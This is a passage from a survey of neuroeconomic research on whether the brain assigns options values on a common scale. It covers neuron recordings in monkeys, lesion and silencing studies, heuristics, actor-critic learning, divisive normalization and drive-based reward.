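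Human imaging studies often find value-related activity closer to the middle of the brain than monkey recordings do. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai find this puzzling because the two areas have different connections. The two species' brains may not correspond exactly, and the poor signal that scanners pick up from the central orbitofrontal cortex may also contribute to the difference. Until researchers resolve this, they may learn little about one area from an experiment on the other.

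### Before the decision

fMRI is a poor guide to timing, because the blood response peaks several seconds after the neurons respond. In the milkshake experiment, it took about six seconds. Evidence that value signals come before choices therefore comes mainly from recordings of neurons.

*Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* (Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo, 2026) analyses recordings from 233 neurons in the amygdalas of two macaques. The monkeys saw two options one after the other, then saw both together and chose one by looking at it. A bar showed how much juice each option could give, and the monkeys had to learn the probability of getting it from experience. The monkeys had nothing to compare the first option with when it appeared, so value signals in that period came before the decision.

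The continuity axiom requires a point of indifference, like the 60% chance of soup that made the ticket exactly as good as the sandwich. Grabenhorst and colleagues found the probability at which a monkey chose two options equally often, and then the probability at which a neuron responded to them equally. Almost any neuron whose activity rises with both probability and amount will have such a point, so the test is whether the neuron's point matches the monkey's.

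When the first option appeared, 28 of the 233 neurons responded to both its probability and its amount. In 16 of these, the point of equal response rose and fell with the monkey's point of indifference. Across the 28 neurons, the difference between the two averaged less than one percentage point, but its standard deviation was 29 points, so the group average matched the monkeys' preferences much better than a typical single measurement did.

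The neurons also reflected the monkeys' attitudes to risk. Both animals accepted gambles that gave less juice on average than the safe alternative. In a separate task, the monkeys watched without choosing. The average activity of groups of neurons was lower for a gamble the monkey would have rejected than for the safe option, higher for one it would have accepted, and about equal when it would have been indifferent.

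When the monkeys watched without having to choose, 10 of 156 amygdala neurons (6%) responded to both probability and amount. In the choice task, 12% did so when the first option appeared and 24% when the second appeared. The tasks differed in other ways, but this suggests that amygdala neurons combine probability and amount mainly when a decision requires it. Constructing a preference would also require combining information when a decision calls for it, although these monkeys were valuing juice rather than answering a new question.

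The neurons could have passed the continuity test without computing expected utility, because prospect theory satisfies the same axiom. Prospect theory also explained one monkey's choices better than expected utility did. The result supports a single scale for probability and amount, but does not show how the brain combines them.

Of the 55 neurons whose activity matched the monkey's coming choice, 21 had also responded to the amount of juice in both options. The signals for amount often came before the signal for the choice. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) found that many orbitofrontal neurons tracked the difference in value between two options when the second one appeared, which is another step a comparison would need.

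A computer model shows how a circuit could get from values to a choice. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) used rewards to train 20 artificial neural networks to choose between goods. All 20 developed units like the offer-value, chosen-value and choice neurons in monkeys, and these became active in that order. Each network's input connections computed the values, and its internal connections compared them. When Battista and colleagues removed the internal connections, the networks could no longer choose but still contained information about value.

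The networks show that such a mechanism can work, but not that the brain uses it. They were also trained to predict future reward, which makes it less surprising that the activity of some units tracked the value of the chosen option.

### Damage that makes choices less stable

Researchers have studied patients with brain damage to find out whether people need these signals to choose consistently. Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011), in *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, tested people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, which includes the vmPFC. These patients were more likely to violate GARP, the condition that choices must meet for a single utility function to explain them, than people without the damage. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai concluded that the damage disrupts the ability to compute or compare values.

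But a person with a perfectly good ranking can also violate GARP if their choices are noisy. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, and chooses the preferred option in each pair with probability *p*. Their three choices form a circle if only the choice between A and C goes wrong, or if only that choice goes right. The total probability is

p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)

The choices form a circle about 5% of the time if *p* is 95%, and about 19% of the time if *p* is 75%. A person with the lower *p* therefore appears about four times as irrational as a person with the higher *p*, although both have the same transitive preferences.

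Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, separated noise from circular preferences by asking people to make the same choices repeatedly. Participants chose between artworks, brands of chocolate bar and gambles. Those with ventromedial frontal damage made more variable choices than the others, but their choices still fitted transitive preferences.

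Damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe makes people's choices less reliable, at least for familiar kinds of goods, but they can still rank options. If the brain computes a value for each option, other areas must be able to support at least a rough version of that computation.

*The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* (Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues, 2019) looked for the source of inconsistent choices in healthy people. In an fMRI scanner, 33 participants each made 108 choices much like those in the Dutch experiment with two accounts. Every participant violated GARP at least once, but most violations were mild. Removing them would have required shrinking the median participant's budgets by 3.6%, compared with 52% for simulated random choosers.

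A single consistency score for each person cannot show what happened in the brain during a particular choice. Kurtz-David and colleagues therefore removed each choice in turn and calculated how much closer the remaining choices came to fitting a utility function. The more the fit improved, the more inconsistent the removed choice was.

Activity in the vmPFC and in two parts of the cingulate cortex was higher during more inconsistent choices. It was also higher when the chosen option had more utility, according to the function that best fitted the person's choices. Activity in the primary visual cortex was unrelated to inconsistency, so the effect was not a general increase across the brain.

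Kurtz-David and colleagues use random variation in the value signal to explain why an area that computes value is more active when a choice goes wrong. If the signal for a mediocre option is briefly too strong, the person may choose that option, and the scanner will pick up the extra activity. Their explanation is a random utility model with the noise located in the brain.

The difficulty of the choices could also explain the result. Part of the cingulate cortex responds to difficulty, and people may be less consistent when a choice is hard. The analysis controlled for how long each choice took, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't eliminate it. The experiment shows that inconsistency and value are related to activity in overlapping areas, but only an intervention can show that fluctuations in that activity cause inconsistent choices.

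### Stimulating and silencing neurons

In animals, researchers can alter the activity of a brain area during a choice. Shi (2022) cites a 2020 experiment by Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues that used electrical stimulation to show that offer values in the orbitofrontal cortex are causally linked to choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* describes a later experiment in which monkeys chose between juices. Weak stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex disrupted the comparison of values but left the offer values unchanged.

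The monkey's choices can show whether the stimulation changes the value of a juice or disrupts the comparison between juices. A change in the value of one juice should shift the exchange rate, so that the monkey demands more or less of the other juice in return. Disrupting the comparison should leave the exchange rate the same but make the monkey's choices less predictable.

Together, the two experiments are good evidence for the mechanistic reading in monkeys choosing between juices. Their orbitofrontal cortex contains value signals, and stimulating it changes what they choose. But an electrode affects many neurons at once, so stimulation cannot easily show what each type of neuron contributes.

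Experiments on rats gave a very different result. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) trained six rats to choose between different numbers of food pellets in flavours such as banana and bacon. They used a virus to make neurons in the medial orbitofrontal cortex sensitive to light, so that a laser could silence them. In half the trials, the laser was on from the start until the rat touched a screen to choose.

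Silencing this area with a laser did not detectably change the rate at which the rats traded pellets of one flavour for another. Over 50 sessions, the rate averaged 1.65 to 1 whether the laser was on or off, and the experiment could have detected a change of about a tenth. Among pairs of flavours with stronger preferences, the rate was 2.03 with the laser off and 2.04 with it on. If the rats had needed this area to value the flavours, silencing it might have made them choose by the number of pellets alone, which would have moved the rate towards 1 to 1.

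The rats' preferences also remained transitive. If one banana pellet is worth 1.5 bacon pellets, and one bacon pellet is worth 2 grain pellets, a banana pellet should be worth 3 grain pellets. Gardner and colleagues checked 15 such sets of three flavours, and the exchange rates were as consistent with the laser on as with it off.

Gardner and colleagues ruled out the possibility that they saw no effect because the laser had failed to silence the neurons. In brain tissue from three of the rats, light made the neurons fire less. They also gave four of the rats from the choice task a different task, in which each new pellet required more presses of a lever. With the laser on, these rats gave up sooner, but they ate just as much when the food was free. Silencing the area therefore reduced how hard the rats would work for food but did not change which food they chose.

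The same laboratory had earlier silenced the lateral orbitofrontal cortex during the choice task, again with no effect on choices. But others have since found effects in rodents:

| | Animal | Area | Effect of silencing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues | Rat | Medial orbitofrontal cortex | No change in choices |
| Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* | Mouse | Lateral orbital area | Erratic exchange rates and more variable choices |
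| Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* | Rat | Ventrolateral orbitofrontal cortex or dorsomedial striatum | Impaired choices |

Rat experiments have produced both results, so species alone does not explain the difference. The result may depend on exactly which area the researchers silence. Studies of brain damage in monkeys also suggest that location matters. After eating their fill of one food, healthy monkeys switch to another. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that damage to the central, but not the medial, orbitofrontal cortex reduces this switching. But Gardner and colleagues cite other work in which medial damage did impair monkeys' decisions about value.

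Gardner and colleagues suggest that several circuits can support a familiar choice, some through habit and others by predicting the consequences. If so, silencing one area may have no effect because another takes over. The null result shows that trained rats can choose between familiar pellets without the medial orbitofrontal cortex, but the area may still contribute when it is working.

The orbitofrontal cortex may matter more when options are new or their values change quickly. Most of the animal experiments cannot test this because the animals need so much practice. The two macaques in the amygdala experiments trained for about 18 and 24 months before the recordings began, so they had far more experience with their options than most people have when choosing a career or a home.

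## The argument that choice needs no common scale of value

Many of the experiments in the last section looked for brain activity that tracks value. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, the neuroscientists Hayden and Niv (2021) object that much of this research assumes the brain chooses by giving each option a value, when it should test whether it does. They accept that the brain can compute values when it has to, but they think it usually chooses in other ways.

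In this argument, "value" means a single number for what an item is worth, on a scale that covers every kind of good. The number has to belong to the item itself, not just to a comparison with another item. Many choices don't seem to need such a number. A very thirsty person offered an orange or a car might take the orange, and someone who has to travel might take the car, without working out what either is worth. People also spend so long comparing brands of tuna that their time is worth more than the money they could save, which would be surprising if the brain routinely put time and money on one scale.

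### Measuring value only through choice

Researchers can't measure value directly, so they infer it from choices, and anything that affects an animal's choices also affects the value they infer. If a monkey looks longer at a bright picture and therefore chooses it more often, researchers will infer that it values the juice signalled by that picture more, and a neuron that responds to attention will seem to track value. Surprise and the vigour of a movement can mislead researchers in the same way. They can correct for influences they measure, but they may miss shifts of attention that occur without eye movements.

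Even if a neuron's activity matched the inferred values perfectly, researchers would need a case in which value and preference differ to show that the neuron encodes value. There is no such case if value is whatever choices reveal. If the two can differ, researchers need a way to measure value apart from choice, which they don't have. Hayden and Niv call this "the neuroeconomic relativity problem", because nothing outside the animal's behaviour fixes the scale.

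A neuron might also respond to which juice is on offer, regardless of its value. Suppose each neuron fired at a different rate for each of three juices, in an order unrelated to the monkey's preferences. A third of such neurons would still seem to follow value, because one of the six possible orders matches the monkey's ranking and another reverses it. This could explain why some orbitofrontal neurons fire more as value rises, others fire less, and most show no relationship. It works less well for the juice-choice neurons, which responded similarly to equally valued amounts of different drinks across many offers.

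A signal can correlate with overall value even if nothing has computed that value. Honeybees looking for a new home send out scouts to inspect sites that differ in about 20 ways, such as size and exposure to wind. Each scout checks only three or four of these, and not very accurately, then signals to the other bees how good the site seemed. Sites compete for followers, and popular ones attract more. Recordings of the scouts' signals would correlate with the quality of the sites, although no bee had added up everything that matters.

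These arguments show that a correlation with value is weak evidence for a value signal, but they don't rule the signal out. They also don't settle whether the brain has a separate number for each option before it compares them, which is the most important question for the mechanistic reading.

### Signals that depend on the alternative

In 1999 Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz reported orbitofrontal neurons that responded more strongly to a preferred reward. The neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. If they had encoded the reward's value on a common scale, their response should have been the same in both cases. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad later found that the value signal for a juice did not depend on the other juice, but Hayden and Niv think most findings suggest that value signals do depend on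 the alternative.

One explanation is that neurons adjust to the range of values on offer because they can fire only so fast. Hayden and Niv prefer a simpler one, that the neurons encode a relative preference. In that case the activity is the result of a comparison, and whatever the brain compared must have come from elsewhere. When options appear one after the other, neurons in several frontal areas track the value of the first option, then track the difference between the two once the second appears. Even the early response contains information about how likely the animal is to choose the first option, but this is hard to interpret because animals are more likely to choose options they value more.

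Hayden and Niv suggest a stricter test based on addition. A monkey learns that each of two pictures predicts 0.1 ml of juice and that a third predicts 0.2 ml. It then sees the two 0.1 ml pictures together for the first time. Neurons that encode value should respond to the pair much as they do to the 0.2 ml picture, but there is no reason to expect this of neurons that encode which picture is on the screen. In 2021 Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had tested this.

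The test allows for a second sip being worth less than the first, since both offers total 0.2 ml. However, a neuron that tracked only the volume of juice would also pass. A better test would compare a pair of different drinks with a single drink that the monkey likes just as much as the pair. The milkshake experiment did something similar in people, but a scanner cannot show what single neurons do.

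Hayden and Niv also want to see the response stay the same when an experimenter changes a preference without changing the reward, for example by showing someone a snack repeatedly. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex does change in such experiments, but someone who believes in value signals can answer that the person has come to value the snack more. Only choice could settle who is right, which is the relativity problem again, so addition is the more useful half of the proposal.

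### Choosing by rule

People can also choose by a heuristic, a shortcut that ignores some of the information. In 2006 Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed the priority heuristic for choices between gambles. For gambles with two outcomes and no losses, it has three steps:

- Compare the smallest amounts each gamble can pay. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, take the gamble with the higher minimum.
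- Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the minimum. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the lower chance.
- Otherwise, take the gamble with the larger top prize.

This rule reproduces Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio effect. When the choice is between a certain 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, the minimums are 3,000 and 0. They differ by more than 400, so the rule picks the certain 3,000. When the choice is between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, both minimums are 0. The chances of getting nothing, 75% and 80%, are too close to decide the choice, so the rule compares the top prizes and picks the 4,000. Most people made both choices. The rule never multiplies a prize by its probability or gives a gamble an overall value.

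Padoa-Schioppa (2015), in *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, replies that such rules work only when the options share measurable attributes. Hayden and Steven Piantadosi had described a heuristic that uses only the attribute on which the options differ most, and claimed it could handle choices between amounts of different juices. But apple and orange flavours, unlike two probabilities, cannot be ranked as larger or smaller. Padoa-Schioppa concludes that the juices can be compared only by their subjective value, and that people face the same difficulty whenever they exchange money for something else.

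The heuristic also fails for some options that do share attributes. Suppose a lottery ticket costs *C* dollars and pays *R* dollars with probability *P*. To a buyer who is indifferent to risk, the ticket is worth *PR* − *C*. Raising the probability by ten percentage points adds $1 to that value if the prize is $10 but $10 if the prize is $100, so the buyer cannot judge the probability separately from the prize.

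The juice argument is not quite decisive, because a monkey could make the same choices without valuing either drink, by following the rule "take the grape juice unless there is more than three times as much water." But it would need a separate rule for every pair of goods. Twenty goods make 190 pairs, while a common scale needs only 20 values. If one food turned out less nourishing than expected, the monkey would have to change 19 rules instead of one value. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, calls this reasoning the "How else?" argument.

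The efficiency of a common scale doesn't prove that the brain uses one, since evolution may have produced something clumsier. But separate rules could easily contradict one another, whereas values on one scale produce mutually consistent exchange rates. The rats in the silencing experiments traded three flavours of pellet at consistent rates, which supports a common scale for those foods.

### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

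Hayden and Niv's alternative to valuation comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards. In some of its methods, the agent learns a value for each action and chooses the action with the highest value. In others, the agent learns a policy, a set of tendencies to act, without learning what each action is worth.

One method of this kind, the actor–critic model, has two parts. The critic learns how much reward to expect in a situation, averaged over everything the agent might do there. After each action, it compares the reward with this expectation. The actor then becomes more likely to repeat the action if the reward was higher than expected, and less likely if it was lower.

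Hayden and Niv illustrate this with four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Suppose the actor starts by choosing each equally often and the critic has learned the average, 2.25 drops. The 1-drop action then yields 1.25 drops less than the average, the 2-drop action 0.25 less, and the 3-drop actions 0.75 more. The actor shifts towards the 3-drop actions, and the critic's expectation rises towards 3. If the actor happens to try one of these two actions more often early on, that action gains more strength, and the actor may end up always choosing it. The final weights could then be 0, 0, 1 and 0.

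Nobody can work out the payoffs from these weights. The fourth action has the same weight as the first, although it pays three times as much. Payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1 drops could have led to the same weights. The critic's estimate of 3 drops doesn't help either, because it applies to the whole situation rather than to any single action. An economist who watched the actor would infer a strict preference for the third action over the fourth, though both pay the same.

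An actor and an agent with stored values would respond differently to a change in the situation. If the third action became impossible, an agent that knew the payoffs would switch to the fourth at once, but an actor with these final weights would have to learn again. Healthy monkeys that have eaten their fill of one food choose another without retraining, so they must have more than a fixed policy.

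Hayden and Niv cite a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues as evidence that people learn policies. Participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. Suppose the worse of the two reward options, B, wins a point 25% of the time, and the better of the two punishment options, C, loses a point 25% of the time. B is better than C, but when participants had to choose between options like these, they tended to take C. They would not do this if they had learned the average payoffs, but they might if they had learned only to avoid B and choose C.

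The brain could also produce the same choices by adjusting each option's value to its context, so that an option seems good if it is better than the options it usually appears with. The experiment is good evidence against values on one fixed scale, but it does not show whether the brain uses a policy or relative values.

### Comparing one attribute at a time

If the brain compares whole options, some neurons should combine everything that makes an option good. Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, looked for such neurons in two monkeys choosing between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the probability of delivery. Each option appeared as two coloured bars, one for each attribute, so an eye tracker could show which attribute of which option a monkey was looking at.

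For some colours a taller bar meant a sweeter drink or a higher probability, and for others a shorter bar did. Bars that follow opposite rules are harder to compare. The monkeys made more mistakes when the rule for an attribute differed between the options, but not when the rule differed between the two attributes of each option. This suggests that they compared sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability. Their eyes also moved most often between bars for the same attribute.

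Perkins and Rich recorded 322 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex. At any moment during the choice, about 10% tracked both attributes of the chosen option in the same direction, as a neuron encoding overall value should. Between 20% and 30% tracked just one attribute. Almost none combined the two attributes of the rejected option, although the brain would need that total to compare overall values.

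Some neurons did seem to compare matching attributes, depending on where the monkey was looking. When it looked at one option's sweetness bar, for example, these neurons tended to fire more if that option was sweeter and less if the other option was sweeter. The pattern reversed when it looked at the other sweetness bar. This looks like subtracting the other option's attribute value from that of the option being looked at, though at most about a tenth of the neurons showed a clear effect of any one attribute in this analysis.

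The monkeys' choices alone could not have revealed this, because the two methods can give the same answer. Suppose sweetness and probability count equally, and option A scores 4 for sweetness and 2 for probability, while option B scores 2 and 5. Adding first gives A 6 and B 7, so B wins by 1. Comparing first gives A a lead of 2 in sweetness and B a lead of 3 in probability, so B again wins by 1.

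This example also shows how much of the common currency survives. To weigh a lead of 2 in sweetness against a lead of 3 in probability, the brain still has to put the two leads on one scale. The experiment therefore counts against separate totals for whole options more than against a common scale. (An animal could avoid even that by choosing whichever option wins on more attributes, but this rule cannot settle a choice in which each option wins on one.)

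The task may have encouraged comparison by attribute, because it showed sweetness and probability as separate bars. Experiments that revealed options or attributes one at a time have found orbitofrontal signals that look more like overall values. Perkins and Rich also note stronger evidence for comparing overall values in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and suggest that the brain may need such values when options have no attributes in common. Padoa-Schioppa's example of such a choice is between apple and orange juice.

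### Sripada's defence

Sripada agrees that people often choose without calculating each option's value at that moment, but argues that a common currency of value is still used elsewhere.

The actor–critic model uses a common scale of value during learning. The critic has to compare 3 drops with 2.25, and if food, drink and safety all train the same actor, they must raise and lower the same weights. A single scale of reward makes that possible. Sripada concludes that all reinforcement learning depends on a common currency, even if some methods use it only while learning. Hayden and Niv had already conceded that these models assume a common scale of reward, but they did not concede that the resulting values are consistent or transitive.

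Sripada adds that the final weights also carry information about value, because they pick out the best actions. This point is weaker, because a policy can identify the best actions without recording how much they are worth. In rock, paper, scissors, the best policy is to play each move a third of the time, whether the players are betting a penny or a house.

For heuristics, the value belongs to the strategy instead of the options. Someone who uses the priority heuristic must have picked it over other ways of deciding. In a model by the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, people learn from experience how good each strategy's results are and how much time it takes, then choose the strategy that best balances the two for the problem at hand. The model did better than three simpler ones in four learning scenarios. Sripada proposes that the brain settles conflicts between habits, planning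 and built-in reactions similarly, by valuing each system as a source of advice. But Sripada concedes that someone following a heuristic does not choose among the options directly by their value.

Finally, some critics, including the psychologists Lukasz Walasek and Gordon Brown, think that context effects rule out a common currency. Sripada answers them by distinguishing axioms from mechanisms. Suppose job candidate A has the better personality, candidate B has the better work ethic, and each gets half the votes. When a third candidate much like A applies, the two similar candidates split A's votes and B keeps half. An extension of decision field theory explains this by shifts in attention between personality and work ethic. When attention is on personality, both similar candidates gain on B, and small random differences decide which of them wins. Value accumulates for each candidate, yet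 the preferences depend on who else has applied.

The example damages utility theory less than either side suggests. If half the voters cared only about personality and half only about work ethic, the votes would split in the same way, even though every voter had an ordinary utility function. The decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option raises another option's share of the choices, is harder to explain with fixed utilities.

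### Divisive normalization

Another mechanism keeps a value for each option but lets the alternatives affect it. In divisive normalization, a neuron's response to one option depends on that option's value divided by a sum that includes the values of all the options present. Glimcher (2022), in *Efficiently irrational*, gives a formula that, with *V* for an option's value, reads:

R₁ = V₁^α / (M + ω₁V₁^α + ω₂V₂^α + …)

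R₁ is the firing rate for option 1, as a share of the maximum. *M* reflects the values the animal has come to expect, each ω sets how strongly an option suppresses the response, and α controls the shape of the curve. Suppose *M* is 10, α and every ω are 1, and the neurons can fire at most 100 times a second.

| Option | Value | Firing rate with A and B | Firing rate with A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
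| A | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| C | 25 | – | 20 |

Adding C raises the denominator from 100 to 125, which shrinks the gap between A and B from 10 to 8, although neither option has changed. If the random variation in this gap follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the signal for A exceeds the signal for B 84% of the time without C and 79% of the time with it. Because C is rarely chosen, B's share of the choices rises when C is added, which a random utility model with fixed utilities does not allow.

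Glimcher argues that such mistakes are worth the energy they save. The brain already uses about a fifth of the energy in a person's food, and more precise signals would use more. Dividing by the surrounding values lets neurons use their limited range for the options available. The term *M* similarly adjusts that range to what an animal has come to expect. In one experiment, after people spent a long time bidding on the snacks they liked least, they offered about 10% more for snacks in general. The effect faded as they got used to the full range of snacks again.

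The theory also suggests how one value signal could produce inconsistent choices. An early brain-imaging study found that the ventral striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex responded to immediate rewards but not delayed ones, which suggested that an impulsive part of the brain was competing with a patient one. When researchers later offered larger delayed rewards, the same areas responded to those too, and the signal fell with delay in line with each person's choices. Glimcher concludes that a single representation of value can be inconsistent.

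Normalization leaves some context effects unexplained. In the table, the formula divides every value by the same number, so A always stays ahead of B. Glimcher acknowledges that the basic model cannot explain clear preference reversals, though versions that normalize each attribute separately can. The basic model also pushes choices between A and B towards an even split whichever option C resembles, whereas a decoy helps the option that is clearly better than it.

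The experimental results are also mixed. According to *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex*, the formula fitted the activity of monkeys' neurons when the animals chose freely, but fitted poorly when only one option could bring a reward. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* reports that the formula is a poor description of the values people learn from rewards. *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making* finds little agreement on whether a third option makes people's choices worse or better.

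Researchers can at least test the divisive normalization model without recording from the brain. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2019) proved in *Choice-theoretic foundations of the divisive normalization model* that the model is equivalent to a set of axioms, a result much like Afriat's theorem for utility maximization.

### A utility function or a reward signal

Sripada and Glimcher defend several quantities under the name of value, but not all of them rank the options, as a utility function must.

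| What has the value | When the brain uses the value | Does it rank the options? |
|---|---|---|
| A reward just received | While learning | Only indirectly, through the policy it trains |
| A strategy for choosing | Before choosing | No |
| An option on a particular menu | While choosing | Yes, but the ranking may change with the menu |
| An option by itself | While choosing | Yes |

Rewards and choices can give opposite rankings. Suppose the trained actor always takes the third action, and the reward for that action then falls from 3 drops to 1. The actor keeps choosing it for a while, even though a function based on reward would now rank it below the fourth action, which still yields 3. If nothing changes and the actor has learned thoroughly, its choices will look as if they maximized reward. That supports the representational reading in stable surroundings, but the actor lacks the values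 that the mechanistic reading requires the brain to compare while choosing.

Sripada's argument from learning therefore supports a scalar reward signal, not a utility function. Even some defenders of value neurons would distinguish the two. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (Barack, 2025) quotes Padoa-Schioppa as saying that values in economic choice and in learning theory in principle "have nothing to do with one another". The common-currency view also becomes too easy to satisfy if learning from reward is enough, because it is then true of almost any animal that learns, including one whose choices fit no utility function.

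Assigning values to decision strategies doesn't provide a utility function over options either. A car buyer might sensibly decide to save time by comparing each pair of cars on whichever feature differs most, and still end up with circular preferences.

A value that depends on the menu comes closest, because it belongs to an option and helps to cause the choice, which fits the mechanistic reading. But if adding an option can reverse someone's preference between two others, no single utility function over the options fits all their choices. As with the last apple in the basket, we could count "A when C is available" as a separate option. The function would then exist, but we couldn't use it to predict choices from a new menu unless we also knew how the brain adjusts its values.

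The evidence for a utility function in the strict sense is strongest for choices like the monkeys' choices between juices, where the value signals did not depend on the other juice on offer. These are also among the simplest choices researchers have studied.

### Whether a brain signal could be "true utility"

Fumagalli (2013), in *The Futile Search for True Utility*, doubts that a value signal in the brain would give economists the quantity they had only inferred from behaviour, as some neuroeconomists have hoped. Economists already use "utility" for a representation of someone's choices, and some psychologists use it for pleasure and pain. A quantity in the brain would be a third thing called utility, and finding it would not show that the other two had been imperfect measures of it.

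It is also unclear whether the brain assigns values to goods or to actions. Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions?*, contrasts the value of a peach with the value of grasping it. Neurons in part of the parietal cortex encode the relative value of eye movements, while the orbitofrontal neurons in the juice experiments encoded the value of the drinks, whichever way the monkey had to look. In other frontal areas, the value encoded also depends on the effort of getting the reward. A peach on a high branch could therefore have a high value in one area and a low value in another, and the recordings don't show which is the person's utility.

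If researchers answer that the right signal is the one that best predicts choices, then choices determine which signal counts as utility, and researchers cannot use the signal to overrule those choices. Predicting choices in the laboratory also would not establish how people behave outside it. Vromen (2010), in *On the surprising finding that expected utility is literally computed*, points out that expected utility theory can predict neural activity in some tasks without accurately predicting what people do, alone or in markets.

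*(F)utility Exposed* (2022) goes further and argues that even a reliable neural measure of utility could not directly show policymakers what is good for people. For example, a brain signal that followed willingness to pay would have been higher in the students who offered more for a keyboard after seeing a high number, although the keyboard was no more useful to them. A scan could help predict what they would buy, but it could not show that the higher price was a better measure of what the keyboard was worth to them.

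## Drives, emotional reactions and reflective override

The canteen customer has resolved to eat more salad and orders one on Monday. On Tuesday, after skipping breakfast, they take the sandwich. On Wednesday they pick up their usual soup without looking at the menu, and on Thursday they reach for a cake beside the till and then put it back. The food is the same every day, so a brain that gave each dish one fixed value would have trouble producing these choices.

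According to the composite claim, several processes produce a person's choices. They can value the same option differently, and circumstances affect which one prevails, so the choices need not come from a single utility function. Such a function might still exist if the processes always combined in the same way.

Processes can also favor different actions while serving the same goal, just as two drivers heading for the same station may take different roads because one of them has heard about a traffic jam. Only a difference in goals would give a person more than one set of values, and much of the evidence for separate processes concerns how they reach a goal rather than which goal they serve.

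### What hunger does to the value of food

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the body's set points, the ideal levels of quantities such as temperature and glucose. Drive is the body's overall distance from its set points. The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive:

reward = drive before − drive after

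We calculate drive by raising each gap between the body's state and its set point to some power, adding the results and taking a root. For a food gap *f* and a water gap *w*, √(f⁴ + w⁴) is one version that meets Keramati and Gutkin's conditions. In the table, a snack adds one unit of food and a drink adds one unit of water.

| Food gap | Water gap | Value of a snack | Value of a drink |
|---|---|---|---|
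| 3 | 1 | 4.93 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.06 | 4.93 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

In the first row, the snack reduces drive from √82 (about 9.06) to √17 (about 4.12). Swapping hunger for thirst reverses the ranking. Adding thirst to hunger makes the snack less valuable, which fits experiments where one need suppresses interest in another. In the last row the body lacks nothing, so a snack takes it past the set point and has negative value.

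The same formula produces caution about gambles. For someone with a food gap of 2 and no thirst, a guaranteed snack reduces drive from 4 to 1, a reward of 3. A coin toss for two snacks or none brings a reward of 4 or 0, which averages 2. The guaranteed snack therefore gives more reward on average, although both offers average one snack.

In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield extend set points from bodily needs to goals such as financial security or professional status. A student who decides to become a lawyer can choose to study for an exam instead of going out because studying brings law school closer, without having to compare every possible future.

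Their evidence includes an experiment in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and were paid according to the number of whichever animal they had fewer of. Activity in the vmPFC tracked how much each choice evened up the numbers, not the total number of animals. But the payment rule rewarded balance, so the experiment shows that the brain can track distance from such a goal, not that people's own goals work this way.

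Drive theories fell out of favour because animals work for things that meet no need. Hungry animals drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories, and animals go on eating after researchers have put food directly into their stomachs. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the brain estimates from taste how much an outcome will reduce drive. In an experiment they discuss, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered it straight to the stomach. The total amount of water, by either route, determined when they stopped. On this account, animals drink saccharin because its taste leads the brain to overestimate how much it will reduce drive. The account is less convincing for the extra bite of dessert after a large meal, and Juechems and Summerfield accept that people do some things just because they enjoy them.

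### A changing need and an unchanging function

The reversal between food and water doesn't refute a utility function that includes the state of the body. We can give each bodily state a utility equal to minus its drive. That function stays the same throughout the table while the bodily state changes, so a snack is worth more when the person is hungry.

Keramati and Gutkin prove a stronger connection. If an animal gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones, the behaviour that maximizes its total reward also minimizes its total drive over time, with later drive discounted in the same way. The result depends on discounting because, without it, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An animal that nearly starved and then recovered would get the same total reward as one that stayed comfortable, because the recovery would cancel out the decline.

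A consistency test that ignores hunger can report a violation when only the person's hunger has changed. We can avoid this by treating a sandwich when hungry and a sandwich when full as different options, as we did with the last apple in the basket. Juechems and Summerfield doubt that this works for everything. They think a learning theory can treat hunger as part of an animal's surroundings fairly naturally, but that treating exam nerves or a vegetarian's convictions the same way is strained.

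That is a problem for theories that need a boundary between the agent and its surroundings. A utility function doesn't need one and can depend on nerves as easily as on glucose. But each added state makes prediction harder, because an observer has to measure it before the choice. This is easy for hunger, because we can ask when the person last ate.

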